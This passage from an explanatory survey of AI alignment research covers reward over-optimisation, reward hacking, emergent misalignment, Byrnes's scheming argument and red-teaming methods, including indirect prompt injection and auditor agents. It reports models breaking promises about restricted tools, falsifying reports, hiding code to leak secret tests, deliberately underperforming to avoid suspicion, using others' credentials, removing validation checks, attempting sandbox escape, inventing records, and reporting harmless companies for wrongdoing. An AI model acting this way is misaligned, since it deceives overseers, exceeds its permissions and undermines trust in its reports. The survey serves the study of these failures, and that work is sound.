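The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to the results. Roughly, α is how fast the true reward rises at first, and β is how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down.

On the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the true reward is 0.9 at d = 1 and peaks at 2.5 at d = 5. It falls back to zero at d = 10, and beyond that the answers are worse than before optimisation. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score would think the answers were still improving. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs.

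These constants are invented and show only the shape of the curve. The divergence in best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, where d is about 3.2. They had chosen the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, so the larger run tested its predictions.

With the same constants, the reinforcement-learning curve would still be rising at d = 10, where its value is 7.7. That doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because the constants differ between the methods and reinforcement learning has to move the policy much further for the same improvement. When the team plotted gold reward against the small model's score instead of distance, the two methods looked much more alike.

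Larger reward models and more training data both improved the results, although reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. The penalty for drift stopped the policy from moving as far, much as ending training early would, but the gold reward at any given distance was no higher. The team cautions that this result may depend on the training settings.

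The experiments used GPT-3-era models and did not account for real raters sometimes approving answers that only look right. The policies were also too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the result to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The curve found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true reward. So dropping the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

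The amount of preference data limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a law in which the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence the developer allows, which equals d². While K is the smaller term, letting the policy move further raises the achievable gain. Once K exceeds log M, further movement risks over-optimisation without any prospect of improvement. More data raises the limit very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the limit by a factor of only about 1.4.

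Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the law explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Using log M without the square root fit almost as well, at 99.0%. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger reward models when the labels contained no noise. The team only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and has not yet tested the law with human preferences or with policies that are trained.

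### Searching for a reward model's errors

If training will exploit a reward model's errors, developers would do better to find them first. A simple way is to have another language model rewrite answers and check which rewrites get the wrong score, but that requires some idea of what the reward model gets wrong. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search.

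To find good answers with low scores, REFORM starts with a policy that gives good answers. At each step the policy proposes several likely next tokens, and REFORM picks the one that most reduces the reward, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. Since every option came from a well-behaved policy, the answer should still be good. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM instead uses a policy trained on flipped preferences to propose the tokens, and picks those that raise the reward.

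The reward model still scores some of these attempts correctly, so REFORM discards them. It keeps a rewritten good answer only if the reward model scores it below the original bad answer, and a rewritten bad answer only if it scores above the original good one. It then adds these cases to the training data with the correct labels and retrains the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang did this for 5% of the training pairs. They chose the pairs that the model separated most confidently, because earlier work suggested these had the most influence.

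The researchers tested REFORM on two sets of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The repaired reward models were on average less affected by padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, but did slightly worse when harmful words were capitalised. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs, which could easily be chance. More strikingly, the reward models ranked between 31% and 37% of unaltered pairs in the wrong order, both before and after the repair.

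The method's labels are a weak point because it assumes that a well-behaved policy's answer is still good after the search has pushed it towards a low score. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest collecting more human judgements to improve the labels. They also say that REFORM finds examples without explaining them and can't generate every possible failure. Repairing the reward model doesn't by itself correct a policy that has already learned from the errors.

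REFORM needs access to the reward model. An outside auditor may have only the finished policy and would have to infer from its behaviour what training rewarded, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) compare a language model's answers before and after reward-based training, treat the later answer in each pair as the preferred one, and look for a reward function that scores it higher. But many different reward functions fit the same pairs equally well.

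Their failure-aware version focuses on the pairs that the estimated reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. The total reward is the sum of a main part learned from all pairs and a correction learned only from these failures. For the failures, the method requires a wider gap between the preferred answer and the other one. The threshold for counting a pair as a failure changes during training, so that the method handles clear mistakes before near-ties.

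Patel and colleagues prove that the extra requirements reduce the set of reward functions that fit the data. This shows less than it may seem to, because their reward function is a weighted sum of features, and multiplying all the weights by ten turns a narrow gap into a wide one without changing any ranking. The smaller set may also be no closer to the truth if some of the pairs are misleading. Their experiments are better evidence. Models trained with the recovered rewards to produce less toxic text did better than models trained on rewards from the standard method, and came close to models trained on the true reward.

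### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

When a reward accepts wrong behaviour, the harm may extend beyond the behaviour it accepts. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined this possibility in a November 2025 study of reward hacking in the company's production training environments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that the harm does extend further. Training on overt hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. Højmark's team attributes this to models treating the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

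The remedies had mixed results. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the model on human feedback after it had learned to hack left it well behaved in some contexts and misaligned in others. In production training, Anthropic has also used inoculation prompting, which means telling the model that hacking is allowed so that it doesn't learn to hack as an act of disobedience. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy.

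Dubiński and colleagues tested why a remedy can look more successful than it is. Earlier work found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones, so the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations.

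Dilution appeared to work on the standard test questions, but it did not prevent misaligned answers when the team added an instruction to format the answer as Python code. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. With the added instruction, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 31.2%. The questions still had nothing to do with programming, but the format resembled the insecure training examples.

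A second experiment shows that the trigger can be an ordinary topic. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. When a user complained of being bored on a road trip, the model never gave a misaligned answer. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave one 8.7% of the time. A developer who tested only the road trip prompt would miss the problem and probably have no reason to suspect it.

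Training on good examples after the bad ones didn't reliably solve the problem. Models that had learned from insecure code could pass the standard tests after training on 10,000 good conversations and still misbehave when a prompt contained coding cues. Inoculation prompting also left some triggers that still caused misbehaviour, though fewer when the model trained on its own outputs. But the remedies often eliminated misbehaviour on ordinary prompts and reduced it on prompts with cues. These were small experiments that used fine-tuning on chosen examples instead of rewards, so the percentages don't carry over to production training. The results still give developers a reason to test a repaired model in contexts that resemble the original hack.

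### Changing what a model has learned about its grader

A model that behaves well because users want it to and one that behaves well because the grader rewards it look the same as long as the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post OpenAI published in July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describe a way to tell the two apart. They changed what a model had learned about its grader and measured how far its behaviour shifted to match. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

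The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and internal memos, that presented the grader's preferences as fact. They couldn't just put the preferences in the prompt, because capable models often treat such a prompt as a test and respond accordingly. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how AI models responded to it, so that a model couldn't copy the response.

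The first tests concerned harmless choices of coding style. In Python, a programmer can build a list with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred comprehensions while users preferred loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The team then measured how often each copy wrote comprehensions. The difference between the two rates, which the team calls the grader gap, shows whether the model follows the grader or the users. The team had to set the grader against another party because, in early trials with only one party, models would infer that if the grader liked comprehensions, users probably did too.

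The team applied this to several checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during training. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests that the model became more sensitive to the grader specifically, not to authority in general.

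The same method gave a more troubling result for honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds it can't complete the task without that tool. One set of documents presented the grader as rewarding completed tasks and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, and the other set reversed this. Højmark and colleagues report that a late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of about 300 attempts with the first set and in 9% with the second. At an early checkpoint the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second evaluation, which tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

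To check the method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right party each time. The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to hack rewards. The one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the hacking less thoroughly.

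These results have significant limits. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tests mostly involved coding, where models get a lot of reward-based training, and the size of the trend varied between evaluations. The team also can't rule out that an unnoticed feature of the documents skewed the comparison. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise less often than before, probably because they all drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two sets' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

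### How often current models hack

Several groups have measured reward hacking or similar behaviour, but they measured different behaviours on different tasks, so no single figure is a general rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In some cases the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the task's secret tests. This comparison counts only the cheating that METR detected, so a model that hid its cheating better would appear to cheat less.

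The Qwen Team measured its two tampering rates, both under 10% of rollouts, in training environments it had already hardened. Højmark and colleagues found that 39% to 42% of transcripts from the two o3 checkpoints ended in an action aimed at the grader. Their tests were designed to bring out reward-seeking, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary work. In one transcript, which they chose for its clarity, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

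Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports signs of grader awareness inside the model in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. That figure covers only awareness, and a model may register that a grader exists and still do the task properly.

### Can a reward tell good behaviour from hidden misbehaviour?

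AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks better graders won't be enough. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on a model's visible actions and their effects, as almost every reward in use does. Such a reward can punish only the violations that overseers detect, so a penalty for lying can't be distinguished from a penalty for getting caught lying. Because no oversight is perfect, some violations will earn a good reward. Byrnes concludes that a sufficiently capable AI would learn to follow the rules unless it could get away with breaking them, and that it would eventually scheme, pretending to cooperate while looking for a chance to do something very harmful.

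Suppose that breaking a rule raises the reward by 1 if overseers don't notice and lowers it by 1 if they do, and that they notice 90% of violations. A policy that can't predict which violations they will notice loses 0.8 on average each time it breaks the rule, so training teaches it to comply. A policy that can predict this perfectly breaks the rule only in the other 10% of cases, and earns an average of 0.1 more per opportunity than a policy that always complies. If unnoticed violations brought no extra reward, these two policies would earn the same. For training to teach selective rule-breaking, hidden violations must therefore raise the reward, and the policy must be able to tell when they will stay hidden.

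A commenter on the post makes a closely related objection, arguing that overseers needn't be perfect as long as the policy can't exploit their mistakes systematically, and that AI assistants could help them keep up as the trained model becomes more capable. Byrnes accepts that this might stop an AI from getting away with much, but his claim is about what it would do if it were sure it wouldn't get caught. He thinks even a few rewarded violations could teach it to want to commit more.

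Developers might also set traps that tempt the model to break a rule and penalise it when it does. Byrnes thinks they should, but only as a check. He compares the model to a prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts but would still leave if the gate was open and the guards were gone. The prisoner has learned which attempts fail, and traps might teach an AI the same thing. He also doesn't expect a model to become honest just because "follow the rules" is the simpler lesson. Game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad unless the ghost is blue.

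The grader experiment supports part of this by showing that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader rewards. OpenAI's post warns that training against misbehaviour may change only those beliefs. But the experiment varied only what the grader rewarded. It didn't test whether the model behaved differently when it expected someone to notice, or whether it had long-term plans. A case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues also cite, comes closer. A model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model did adjust its behaviour to avoid detection, though this is a single incident and concerns a test score.

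Byrnes's argument is mainly about future systems that plan ahead much as people do. He extends it to language models only if they come to get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. Today's training rewards what a model does over a fairly short period, and the same commenter points out that a secret bid for power would get no reward unless it produced results within that period. Byrnes replies that people readily plan beyond anything they have been rewarded for, citing his ten-year-old's 30-year career plan. Another commenter expects the period to grow to a year or more as companies train models on longer tasks.

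A different kind of reward might not avoid the problem. Byrnes is more hopeful about rewards that also depend on what happens inside the model, but a commenter argues that a capable model might also learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agrees, saying the argument applies to some rewards of this type.

Another suggestion is to make the reward pessimistic, for instance by subtracting five standard deviations of the reward model's uncertainty from each estimate. This could well help with the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, where the policy moves towards unusual answers that the reward model can't assess reliably. It would do less against well-hidden misbehaviour, because a rollout that looks entirely normal wouldn't raise the reward model's uncertainty.

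## How does red-teaming find failures that training missed?

Red-teaming searches for failures deliberately, so it can find ones that are too rare to appear in most batches of rollouts, or that occur only in situations the training tasks left out. In early work on chat models, people often thought up the attacks and judged whether each one worked. Developers have since given more and more of this work to other models, which allows much larger searches but makes the results depend on which attacks the attacking model tends to try and on the judging model's errors.

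### People as attackers

Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States for one of the larger early red-teaming efforts, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Nearly all of them came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour.

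Each worker had open-ended instructions to chat with an AI assistant and try to make it say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The researchers listed a few sample topics and asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per conversation and write down their plan before starting. They deliberately didn't define "harmful" and encouraged workers to choose topics they could tolerate.

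After each message, the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to catch a failure. Anthropic also used the pairs of better and worse replies to train a reward model for harmlessness. At the end of each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings about 35% of attacks succeeded.

Other people often disagreed with these ratings. Three reviewers rated 1,000 of the transcripts, and agreement among them and the original worker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

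Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, some with safety measures and some without. One result shows why a live attacker can find failures that fixed tests miss. Anthropic had previously found that showing a model examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations made it less toxic on a fixed set of prompts. Against the red team, a model with these examples did no better than one without them. Ganguli and colleagues suggest this is because the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a person in conversation.

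Larger models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback were harder to attack, at least according to the harmlessness reward model. But training had explicitly raised their scores on that reward model, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

The search was also less varied than 324 attackers might suggest. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a fill-in-the-blank request for insults, perhaps because they were paid by the task. Nobody tried to get harmful code, although the models had trained partly on Python. Anthropic's own staff had informally found that asking a model to play a malevolent character could produce harmful answers, but the released dataset contains no such attacks. The researchers also didn't know whether workers who asked about weapons or drugs had the expertise to tell if the answers were dangerous.

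### One model questions another

Earlier that year, researchers at DeepMind had automated both the attacking and the judging. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model writes a question, the target model answers it, and a classifier estimates whether the answer is harmful. The researchers then group the harmful answers and look for patterns.

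Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. In the simplest version, the researchers gave Gopher the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. It wrote 500,000 questions, and the classifier marked 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive. The low rate matters less because generating more questions takes little effort.

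The team could search for another kind of failure by changing the attacker's prompt, which usually took a few minutes. They found that the chatbot gave out real phone numbers as its own, repeated passages from its training data, and discussed some groups of people more offensively than others. They also generated whole conversations and found that one offensive reply made further ones more likely.

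Human and model red-teamers tended to find different failures. In an earlier dataset of human attacks, 36% of the opening questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automated version. The automated search found innocent questions that got offensive answers, so an ordinary user could run into these failures without trying.

The attacker and the classifier both limit what such a search can find. The attacking language model seldom writes about subjects that were rare in its training text, so it will seldom test them. A person who reads the replies marked as offensive can correct the classifier's false alarms, but probably nobody will ever look at the offensive replies it misses. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the classifier's threshold to catch more of these, though this also produces more false alarms.

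### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Once some questions have worked, researchers can train the attacker to produce more like them. Perez and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, using the classifier's score as the reward. The best-scoring attacker got an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had learned that asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well.

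The reward doesn't favor variety, because an attacker that repeats one reliable question earns as much as one that finds a thousand equally reliable ones. Small differences in how often questions work also become large differences in how often the attacker asks them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one question works 60% of the time and another works 50%. If the penalty for drift has a weight β of 0.02, the e^(r/β) rule for the best policy multiplies the ratio of the first question's frequency to the second's by e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148, even though a developer would want to know about both.

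A larger β preserves more variety, but only by keeping the attacker close to a starting model that may be bad at attacking. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, tried several values of β and found none that produced both effective and varied questions. They therefore gave the attacker credit for novelty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,R(y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;-\;\lambda_E \log \pi(x)\;+\;\sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

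Here π is the attacker, x is its question, y is the target's reply, and R(y) is the classifier's score for how toxic the reply is. The term with log π(x) rewards randomness, because it is larger for questions that the attacker was unlikely to write. Each B_i(x) measures how much the question differs from the earlier ones, one by comparing short runs of words and the other by comparing meaning. The λs set how much each term counts.

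The novelty terms depend on what the attacker has already tried, so the reward for a question falls each time the attacker repeats it. Suppose a reliable question gets a reward of 1 for success, but repetition has lowered its novelty term to −0.5. Its total reward is now 0.5, so a new question with a novelty term of 0 does better if it works 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6. Rewarding randomness doesn't have this effect, since a random attacker can keep drawing from the same small set of questions. When Hong and colleagues tested the terms separately, rewarding randomness alone increased variety only slightly.

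Against two models trained to follow instructions, the attacker with all the terms found more effective and more varied questions than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Hong and colleagues think better exploration helps with both because effective questions are hard to find.

They also attacked a chat version of Meta's Llama 2, which had produced no toxic replies in an official test with fixed prompts. Their attacker had only 137 million parameters, yet it found 196 prompts with replies that the classifier called toxic. The classifier probably inflated this count, because the four examples in the main text are odd or mistaken answers that few people would call toxic. One reply, which wrongly states that a child can't do anything for a parent, was given an 85% chance of being toxic. Another, which tells the user that a language model can't become a doctor, scored 94%.

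Novelty rewards are also hard to balance. If they count for too much, the attacker can earn reward with questions that are new but harmless. *DiveR-CT* (2024), another paper on varied attacks, reports that rewards based on past attempts can increase variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

### Giving the attacker many goals

Another way to prevent repetition is to vary what counts as success. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first have a language model write a long list of goals for the attacker, or extract the goals from an existing dataset of human attacks. Each goal comes with a criterion that a grader can check with a yes-or-no question about the target's reply. For example, if the goal is to make the target encourage daily exercise when nobody asked it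 to, the grader judges whether the reply does that, and the reward is the probability the grader gives to "yes".

An attacker can't meet all these goals by repeating one question. The goals only need to be varied. They don't have to work as attacks themselves, because the attacker learns to make effective attacks during training. For unsafe content, the team averages the grader's answer with the score from a general moderation model, so a successful attack has to both achieve its goal and break the general policy.

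The OpenAI team found that its attacker still relied on a small set of tactics, even when the goals differed. The team therefore had the attacker try each goal several times, showed it its earlier attempts, and rewarded it for succeeding in a different way each time. The measure of difference focuses on style and tactics, so the attacker can't earn the reward just by changing the subject. The team reports that the attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods, and no less effective.

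Separate criteria also let red-teamers search for failures that no general classifier covers. Beutel and colleagues applied the method to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or other material that the model reads while working for a user. The unwanted behaviour could be almost anything the user didn't ask for, even something as harmless as replying in another language.

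*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to goals the attacker was not trained on. The NVIDIA researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, as the attacker. A larger model turned each goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging the reply. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for an unsuccessful one and −0.2 for output with no usable attack.

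Training the attacker on one set of goals also raised its success rate on unfamiliar goals, but by much less. On the familiar goals, which mostly concerned offensive content, the rate rose from 33.89% to 85%. On the unfamiliar goals, which concerned code and software security, it rose from 20.87% to 29.35%. Another version of the attacker, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the unfamiliar goals.

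The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable because a language model judged results for the familiar goals, while programs that search for particular text patterns judged results for the unfamiliar ones. These programs missed some replies that contained the code in question. For some goals, every score was zero because the automatically written instructions no longer matched what the program checked for. Each result also comes from a single training run.

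Training on many goals didn't make the attacks more varied. On average, successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more diverse than those from the best of the trained models, though among the trained models, the more successful ones tended to produce more diverse attacks. Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set. In one configuration, this improved both diversity and success on unfamiliar goals, with a small loss on familiar ones. When they added the reward to their best configuration, training collapsed and the attacker performed very poorly. They suggest that further tuning might fix this but lacked the computing power to check.

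### Searching for mistakes about images

The same methods can search for ordinary mistakes. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained a questioner to find out what models that read both images and text get wrong. The questioner looks at a photograph and writes questions about it, the target model answers, and a third model checks both. A valid question has to be grammatical, stand on its own, depend on the image and have one clear answer. The reward is

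$$R=\lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}}+\delta_{\text{form}})\,V\,(1-C)\;-\;\lambda_2\,(1-V),$$

where V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the target answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The two δ terms measure novelty. δ_meaning is low if the question resembles one that the target already got wrong for the same image. δ_form is 1 divided by one more than the number of earlier questions with the same opening words. A question that starts with "How many" gets 1 if no recorded question has started that way, but only 0.2 after four have.

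This formula multiplies novelty by success, so a new question gets no reward for its novelty unless it is valid and the target gets it wrong. Hong and colleagues instead add novelty and success, so a harmless new question can still get some reward.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, as both questioner and target. They compared the method with an untrained questioner and with ConMe, an earlier method that writes follow-up questions based on the target's first answers. They also sorted the valid questions by the skills needed to answer them, such as reading signs or spotting damage.

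| Questioner | Valid questions answered wrongly | Distinct skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.20% | 109 |
| ConMe | 39.89% | 107 |
| Trained, without novelty terms | 66.70% | 108 |
| Trained, with novelty terms | 47.58% | 126 |

The last column counts the skills that the questions tested, not separate failures. The questioner without novelty terms has by far the highest failure rate, but it reused a few question templates that reliably caused failures. A developer who chose a method by failure rate alone would pick the narrower search.

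The trained questioners tested 11 skills that none of the other methods did, and the target failed at these about half the time. They missed six skills that the other methods tested, on which the target failed about 28% of the time. Some weaknesses persisted in larger targets. For example, a newer model of 8 billion parameters still failed at sign recognition in about half of cases, while errors in detecting fine differences fell from 58.2% to 12.2%. An independent model judged the final results, and human raters agreed with 75% of its verdicts on the answers, so some of the failures are open to dispute.

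### Rewarding attacks that didn't work

A trained attacker also learns from a reward, so errors in that reward can distort what it learns. In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues used one of the pattern-matching programs directly as an attacker's reward. They found that the attacks were usually simpler and that reward hacking increased.

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (November 2026), Liu, Kemik and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia train attackers against guardrails, which are filters that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. In each round, the attacker writes 12 attacks for each of four goals, a judge scores the replies, and training favours the attacks that did better than others with the same goal.

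One of their tasks is to get a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, past a filter that should detect it. An attacker that leaves out the number or changes a digit can seem to succeed even though the filter had nothing to find. The bank's system already withheld the reward if the exact number was missing, but requiring an exact match can also reject a number written in an unusual way, which would be a real test of the filter.

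For other goals, the judge was Claude Opus 4.8, which sometimes counted an attack as a success when it had caused the wrong violation. Suppose the goal is to get a recipe from a model that shouldn't provide one, and the model reveals someone's email address instead. The model has failed, but the attack hasn't achieved its goal. Liu and colleagues picked out 274 attacks that Opus had counted as successes even though its explanations suggested this kind of mismatch. One of the researchers reviewed them by hand and concluded that none had achieved its goal.

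These cases show that a capable judge can reward an attack that didn't do what it was meant to, but the team chose them because they looked suspicious, so they don't show how often this happens. The team also didn't establish that the attacker had learned to exploit the errors. Even so, a single error can considerably affect training. If one attack in a group of 12 gets an undeserved reward of 1 and the others get 0, the bank's formula gives it an advantage of about 2.4, compared with −0.2 for each of the others. Training will then make similar attacks more likely, and the system may generate more goals that earn reward in the same misleading way.

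A second judge could catch some of these errors. Jev, a commercial model designed for quick decisions, rejected 223 of the 274 false successes. In a broader set of attacks, it accepted only 66.5% of those that Opus had counted as successes, and it is unclear how many of the others were Opus's mistakes and how many were real violations that Jev missed. Another small model agreed with Opus 92.3% of the time after the team trained it on Opus's verdicts, but it could have learned Opus's errors from them. Nobody has yet tested whether replacing the judge produces a better attacker.

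### Agents that build the whole test

Most of the attackers so far write only a single message. But many failures of AI agents take longer to develop and depend on the agent's environment, such as which files exist or what a tool returns. An auditor agent builds that environment, watches what the tested model does, and adjusts its next attempt accordingly.

Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, works in this way. A person first describes what to look for in a short instruction, written in ordinary language. The auditor writes the tested model's background instructions, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the model calls. After each response, it decides how to continue, and it can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for several kinds of behaviour, such as deception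 and flattery, so that people can read the most worrying transcripts first.

In Anthropic's first trial of Petri, some models tried to report a company for wrongdoing even though its conduct was plainly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. A test written in advance would probably not have included that case, because whoever wrote it would have had to suspect that a model might react to conduct that only looked like wrongdoing.

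Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, studies one behaviour in more depth. From a description of the behaviour, it works out what would count as an example. It then generates many scenarios that could bring the behaviour out, runs the tested model in them and judges the results. A developer might use Petri to find an unexpected behaviour and Bloom to see how readily it appears across different scenarios.

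In December 2026, OpenAI described its auditor agents. The company uses them to look for failures that may be too rare to show up in routine use, that need conditions its existing tests don't cover, or that would be too harmful to risk in a released product. The auditors get a lot of computing power and can change the task and the environment between attempts.

In these audits, some models used other people's credentials to complete a task or removed validation checks that were blocking their progress. Others tried to get out of their isolated environment to recover lost data, or invented records to replace missing ones without telling the user. These behaviors can all help a model finish a task or appear to finish it, so a reward for completed tasks could easily encourage them.

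When an audit reveals a gap in OpenAI's tests, the company validates the finding and turns it into a fixed test, which it can use to compare models and try out remedies. It also uses the audits to see whether its safeguards would detect and contain the behaviour. OpenAI hasn't published how many attempts the auditors made or how often they succeeded, so the audits show that these failures are possible but not how easily they occur.

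### Why a successful attack isn't a failure rate

Even a published success rate doesn't measure how often users will meet the failure, because it depends on the attacker as well as the model. The chatbot that Perez and colleagues tested gave offensive replies to 3.7% of the first attacker's questions and to more than 40% of the trained attacker's, though neither the chatbot nor the classifier had changed. In Jain and colleagues' study, the newer 8-billion-parameter model got 29.37% of valid questions wrong when a small model generated them, and 38.97% when a larger one did. None of these attackers was meant to reproduce the questions ordinary users ask.

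A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. Perez and colleagues treat such a result as evidence of low risk, but only for the kinds of question the attacker asked. Anthropic's human red-teaming included no attacks involving code, so even if the models had resisted every attack, the results would not have shown whether they would write harmful programs.

A problem can matter even if red-teaming finds few examples of it. Suppose an attacker asks about medicines once in every 10,000 questions, while users ask about them once in every 100. If the model is equally likely to fail on the attacker's medicine questions and the users', these failures will be 100 times as common in real use as they were in the search. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend examining small groups of failures as well as large ones.

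## How is an unsafe output recognised?

The number of failures a test finds depends on how well its judge recognises unsafe outputs. Developers mainly use fixed rules, trained safety classifiers, language models that apply written criteria, and human experts as judges. All of them miss some unsafe outputs and flag some safe ones, and because they make different errors, two judges can disagree about which of two models is easier to attack. When unsafe outputs are rare, even an accurate judge can flag more safe outputs than unsafe ones. A developer who knows a judge's error rates can partly correct for them, but this doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing, for example by counting every refusal as safe.

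### Measuring a detector's errors

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of safe outputs that it doesn't flag. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe. It depends on both sensitivity and specificity, and on how common unsafe outputs are.

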